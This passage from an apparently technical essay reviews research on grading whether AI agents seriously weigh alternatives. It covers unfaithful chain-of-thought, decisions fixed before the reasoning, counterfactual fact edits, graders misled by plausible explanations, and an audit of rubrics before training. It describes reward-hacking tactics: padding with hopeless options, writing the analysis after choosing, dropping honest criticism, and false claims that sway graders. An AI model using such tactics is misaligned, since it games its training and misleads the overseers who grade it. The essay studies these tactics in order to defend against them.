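| Checklist item | Human writers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise: possible within the scenario's limits | 80.0 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 81.8 |
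| Compromise: gives both sides real weight | 57.3 | 79.8 | 73.0 | 60.8 |
| Compromise: has a sound way to settle the trade-off | 57.8 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 69.0 |
| Reframed: possible within the scenario's limits | 76.0 | 79.5 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Reframed: changes the structure of the dilemma | 60.0 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |

GPT-5 beat the human writers by about 30 points on the trade-off and on changing the dilemma's structure, but by only 4 to 5 points on whether the action was possible. In a separate comparison, 61 online raters chose between pairs of alternatives. GPT-5's reframed alternatives won 67.7 percent of the time overall but only 43.8 percent on feasibility, about the same as the human-written ones (43.0 percent). An overall score would have hidden this weakness, which is a reason to require feasibility for any credit, as the specimen rubric does.

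The checklist's reliability is unclear because Choi and colleagues don't report how often the two evaluators agreed. No language model applied the checklist, so the study can't show whether an AI grader would give similar scores.

The reported agreement figures compare the models' choices with people's. When most people preferred one of the added alternatives, the average model also chose one in 69 percent of the film dilemmas and 65 percent of the AI dilemmas. When people preferred one of the two original options, the models did so only half the time.

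One result suggests that models find model-written alternatives more attractive than people do, which could make an AI grader too generous to a model in training. In dilemmas where people had written the added alternatives, 15 models chose one of them 41 percent of the time on average. Where GPT-5 had written them, the models did so 82 percent of the time, and models from other companies showed the same pattern. People chose the added alternatives about equally often in both cases (60 and 62 percent). The two sets contained different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap, but that difference alone would probably have changed people's choices too.

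The study also barely addresses weighing, since each alternative was a proposal of about 25 words with no argument for or against it. Still, its checklist is a better starting point than counting reasons. In *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, an AI grader scores answers on five dimensions, including feasibility, by how many reasons they cover from a reference library. An agent could raise that score by mentioning more reasons without weighing any of them.

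### Did the listed option affect the choice?

An agent could choose an option first, write the comparison afterwards, and still pass every test in the sample rubric. Research on chains of thought offers some ways to investigate this.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed a True-Thinking Score for single steps of a model's working. They treat each sentence as a step and disturb it, usually by changing its numbers by 1 to 3. They then make the model answer immediately and record how much its confidence in its original answer has changed. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also disturbed. The score is the average size of the two changes:

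$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{disturbed}}|\right).$$

Suppose disturbing a step lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is (0.01 + 0.40)/2 = 0.205. The step was unnecessary because the model's other working led to the same answer, but it could support that answer when the rest was unreliable. A test that only removed the step from intact working would not have shown this support.

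Many steps had almost no effect either way. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35 percent for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps left its accuracy mostly intact.

Most of the steps that had little effect on the answer were intermediate calculations, but one category was "alternative route", in which the model writes phrases such as "another way". In one example, a model worked out that 20 percent of 50 percent of 80 is 8, then tried "another approach" by multiplying the percentages first. That second passage had little effect on its answer.

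This example also shows why a low score doesn't prove that a step was for show. A second method that confirms the first should leave the answer unchanged, and so should an honestly rejected option. If an agent considers the backup provider, finds that the main provider is working and rules the backup out, deleting its discussion of the backup will probably not change its recommendation. Zhao and colleagues describe their measure as approximate and focused on mathematics, although they found a similar spread of scores on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A repair plan has few numbers to change, so a developer applying the measure to one would have to rewrite or remove whole arguments.

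Long deliberation isn't good evidence of serious weighing either. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' immediate guesses, 64 per question, with the answers they reached after reasoning. Across three models and three sets of questions, the reasoning was 21 to 43 percent longer when the guesses were further from the reasoned answer. Harder questions don't seem to explain this, because the models took about as long to reach their first full answer whether the guesses were near or far, and the extra text came afterwards as they kept rechecking.

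To test the cause, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as one model reached an answer. The rest of its reasoning became 31 to 53 percent shorter, and accuracy hardly changed. An agent that keeps returning to the backup provider may therefore be reacting to a first guess rather than to new evidence. But reasoning also corrected many bad guesses. On one set of competition problems, at most 3 percent of immediate guesses were right, compared with 63 to 77 percent of answers reached after reasoning.

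Other researchers look in the model's internal activity for a decision made before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from that activity whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before its reasoning began. Altering the activity to push the decision the other way changed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision instead of opposing it.

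However, the timing seems to depend on the model and how it was trained. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason about whether to intervene showed little sign of a decision until near the end of its reasoning. A version that answered without reasoning had already decided at the prompt.

These readings can also mislead when a model is discussing several options. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined a small model's internal activity just before it named an option that it would later reject. The activity revealed the option it was about to name 97 percent of the time, but the final choice only 22 percent of the time, when chance was 19 percent. With a different model, task and method, the final choice was easier to read. Developers can't yet rely on such readings to tell which options an agent seriously considered.

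### Changing the facts so that a rival should win

A more direct test is to change the facts the agent gave as its reasons. Suppose the agent rejects the backup provider because the main provider is working and the failures began right after the release. A developer can rewrite the case so that the main provider reports an outage and the failures began ten minutes before the release. If the agent took its stated reasons seriously, it should now recommend the backup provider.

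The sample rubric makes this test easier to build because every winning condition describes a change to the facts. A program could have a model edit the case so that the agent's condition holds, then run the agent again. An agent that wrote the condition only to earn the half mark would often ignore the change.

The closest published experiment is Rastogi's *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026). Small open models chose between people or films described in short profiles, then named an option they had ruled out and a fact missing from its profile. For example, a model might reject a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death.

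An early pilot with three models and 40 questions suggests that such statements can mean little. The models gave a reason of this kind in 20.8 percent of cases without prompting and in 72.5 percent when asked, but their accuracy stayed at about 68 percent. In nearly a third of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile.

In the main experiment, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the question again. For comparison, other versions added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, or put the same two sentences in the profile of an option the model had never mentioned.

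With three models and four options per question, the relevant fact moved the choice to the rejected option in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. The choice usually stayed the same across the roughly 380 questions. Three other models showed a smaller difference that could be due to chance (10 cases against 6). With six options, the irrelevant sentence also moved the choice to the rejected option in 36 cases where it did not move it to the unmentioned one, and the reverse happened in 9. A developer who added only the relevant fact could therefore mistake the effect of an added sentence for a response to the reason.

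Adding a missing fact doesn't necessarily make the rejected option right, so staying with the original choice was often correct. Of the 37 questions where Rastogi could check this, the new fact made the rejected option right in only 6, and the model switched in 1. Six cases are too few to draw a conclusion from, but the low share shows why the edited case must make the rejected option the clear winner.

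An early version of the program that read the models' answers made errors in 17.1 percent of the responses that could be checked, recording an option the model had just rejected as the one it chose. If uncorrected, these errors would have produced six statistically significant results instead of four.

For the payments failure, a developer could run the agent twenty times on the original case, twenty with the outage, and twenty with an irrelevant fact about the backup provider, such as a new office. The developer could then judge the results by the thresholds in a study of prompt edits. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) counted an edit as having an effect if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. It did not use cases in between.

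Passing this test would show that the agent responds to the relevant facts, but not that its written analysis caused the response. An agent might choose the backup provider during an outage even if it never mentioned that option in the original case. A developer who mainly wants good decisions may not mind this. An agent can also fail for a good reason, if the edited case still contains other evidence pointing to the release. The test requires many extra runs, so it suits occasional checks better than scoring every training answer.

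### Fluent analysis can also be faked

A rubric that rewards analysis gives a model a reason to write convincing analysis, whether or not it is sound. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how explanations affect graders. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct, first without an explanation and then with one.

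The graders rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers when given no explanation, 29.7 percent when given a plain justification, and 28.6 percent when given a step-by-step one. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than plain ones, with 29.9 percent of wrong answers rejected. Explanations also led the graders to reject fewer correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The explanations made the graders more lenient but not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

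The explanation had to fit the case. Generic text with no relevant content made the graders slightly stricter, and an explanation from a different question made them much stricter. An agent would therefore gain little from pasting the same analysis under every option, but it could gain from a specific, false claim about the backup provider.

Two graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, though Luna was swayed in a second set of questions. Knowing the answer helped graders but did not fully protect them. On easy questions, which they could answer 93 percent of the time, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84 to 77 percent.

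Cai and colleagues found that, on average, telling graders to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25 percent relative to the rate with persuasive explanations, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13 percent. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one grader given the conservative instruction to a loss of 1 point for another. To apply the second instruction to alternatives, the grader would write its own list of serious rivals before reading the agent's.

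Reference material may help more, since none of these graders had a correct answer to consult. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) gives its grader the relevant facts, a model line of reasoning and the correct verdict. On 100 tasks, the grader's scores for agents' reasoning correlated with human scores at 0.92. The payments failure has no proven verdict, but a case writer can still supply the facts, such as what the status page showed and when the failures began.

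With those facts, a grader could catch false claims, but it still couldn't tell whether a true and relevant analysis had influenced the agent. That matters less to the engineer, who can use a correct reason for rejecting the backup provider even if the agent thought of it after choosing.

### An audit to run before training

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, concludes that a rubric below a certain quality can do more harm than no rubric. Before training, a developer can check an alternatives criterion by editing good answers and recording how their scores change. The table shows the scores that the specimen rubric should give to edited versions of Answer A.

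| Edit to Answer A | Correct score |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Reword every sentence | 4 |
| Add five hopeless options | 4 |
| Keep the options' names and delete the analysis | 0 |
| Replace the backup provider with its straw version | 1.5 |
| Remove the feature switch, the strongest rival | 2 |
| Add a sound analysis of capacity | 5.5 |

The developer should apply the edits to a few hundred answers from the model that is about to be trained, covering many different decisions. Rewording shows how much scores change when only the wording does, and grading the unedited answers twice gives a second estimate of this noise. If adding hopeless options raises the score by more than rewording does, training will probably encourage padding. If deleting the analysis hardly lowers the score, the criterion rewards naming options, whether or not the answer analyzes them. The last edit guards against a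 grader that simply marks down long answers.

The developer should also read the answers whose scores rose most after a harmful edit, because they show weaknesses in the grading that a model in training is likely to find. If rewording the criterion and using a stronger grader don't fix these weaknesses, dropping the criterion may be safer than training on it.

Hand edits cover only the tricks the developer has thought of. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used GEPA to look for other tricks. GEPA has one language model repeatedly rewrite another's instructions for a task, and keeps the versions that earn more reward. When the reward has a loophole, the instructions that exploit it often describe the trick in plain words. They did so more consistently than the written reasoning of models that had learned similar tricks through reinforcement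 learning.

One of their tasks resembles an alternatives criterion. The model had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases, then list every reason why its links might be invalid. The grader read both the chain and the criticism, so the model could score higher by leaving out honest criticism. An agent that makes a good case for a rival option also risks a lower score, because the grader may start to doubt the agent's recommendation. Under the specimen rubric, the agent might respond by choosing unlikely-sounding conditions under which the rival would win.

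This search takes fairly little compute, since reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model on the same tasks. But it may miss tricks. Biddulph and Carroll chose loopholes that a model can exploit without reasoning, and in most runs they told the rewriting model to look for exploits. A developer could give the rewriting model the alternatives criterion and the same instruction, then read the highest-scoring prompts for advice such as "always name three options and give each a short condition".
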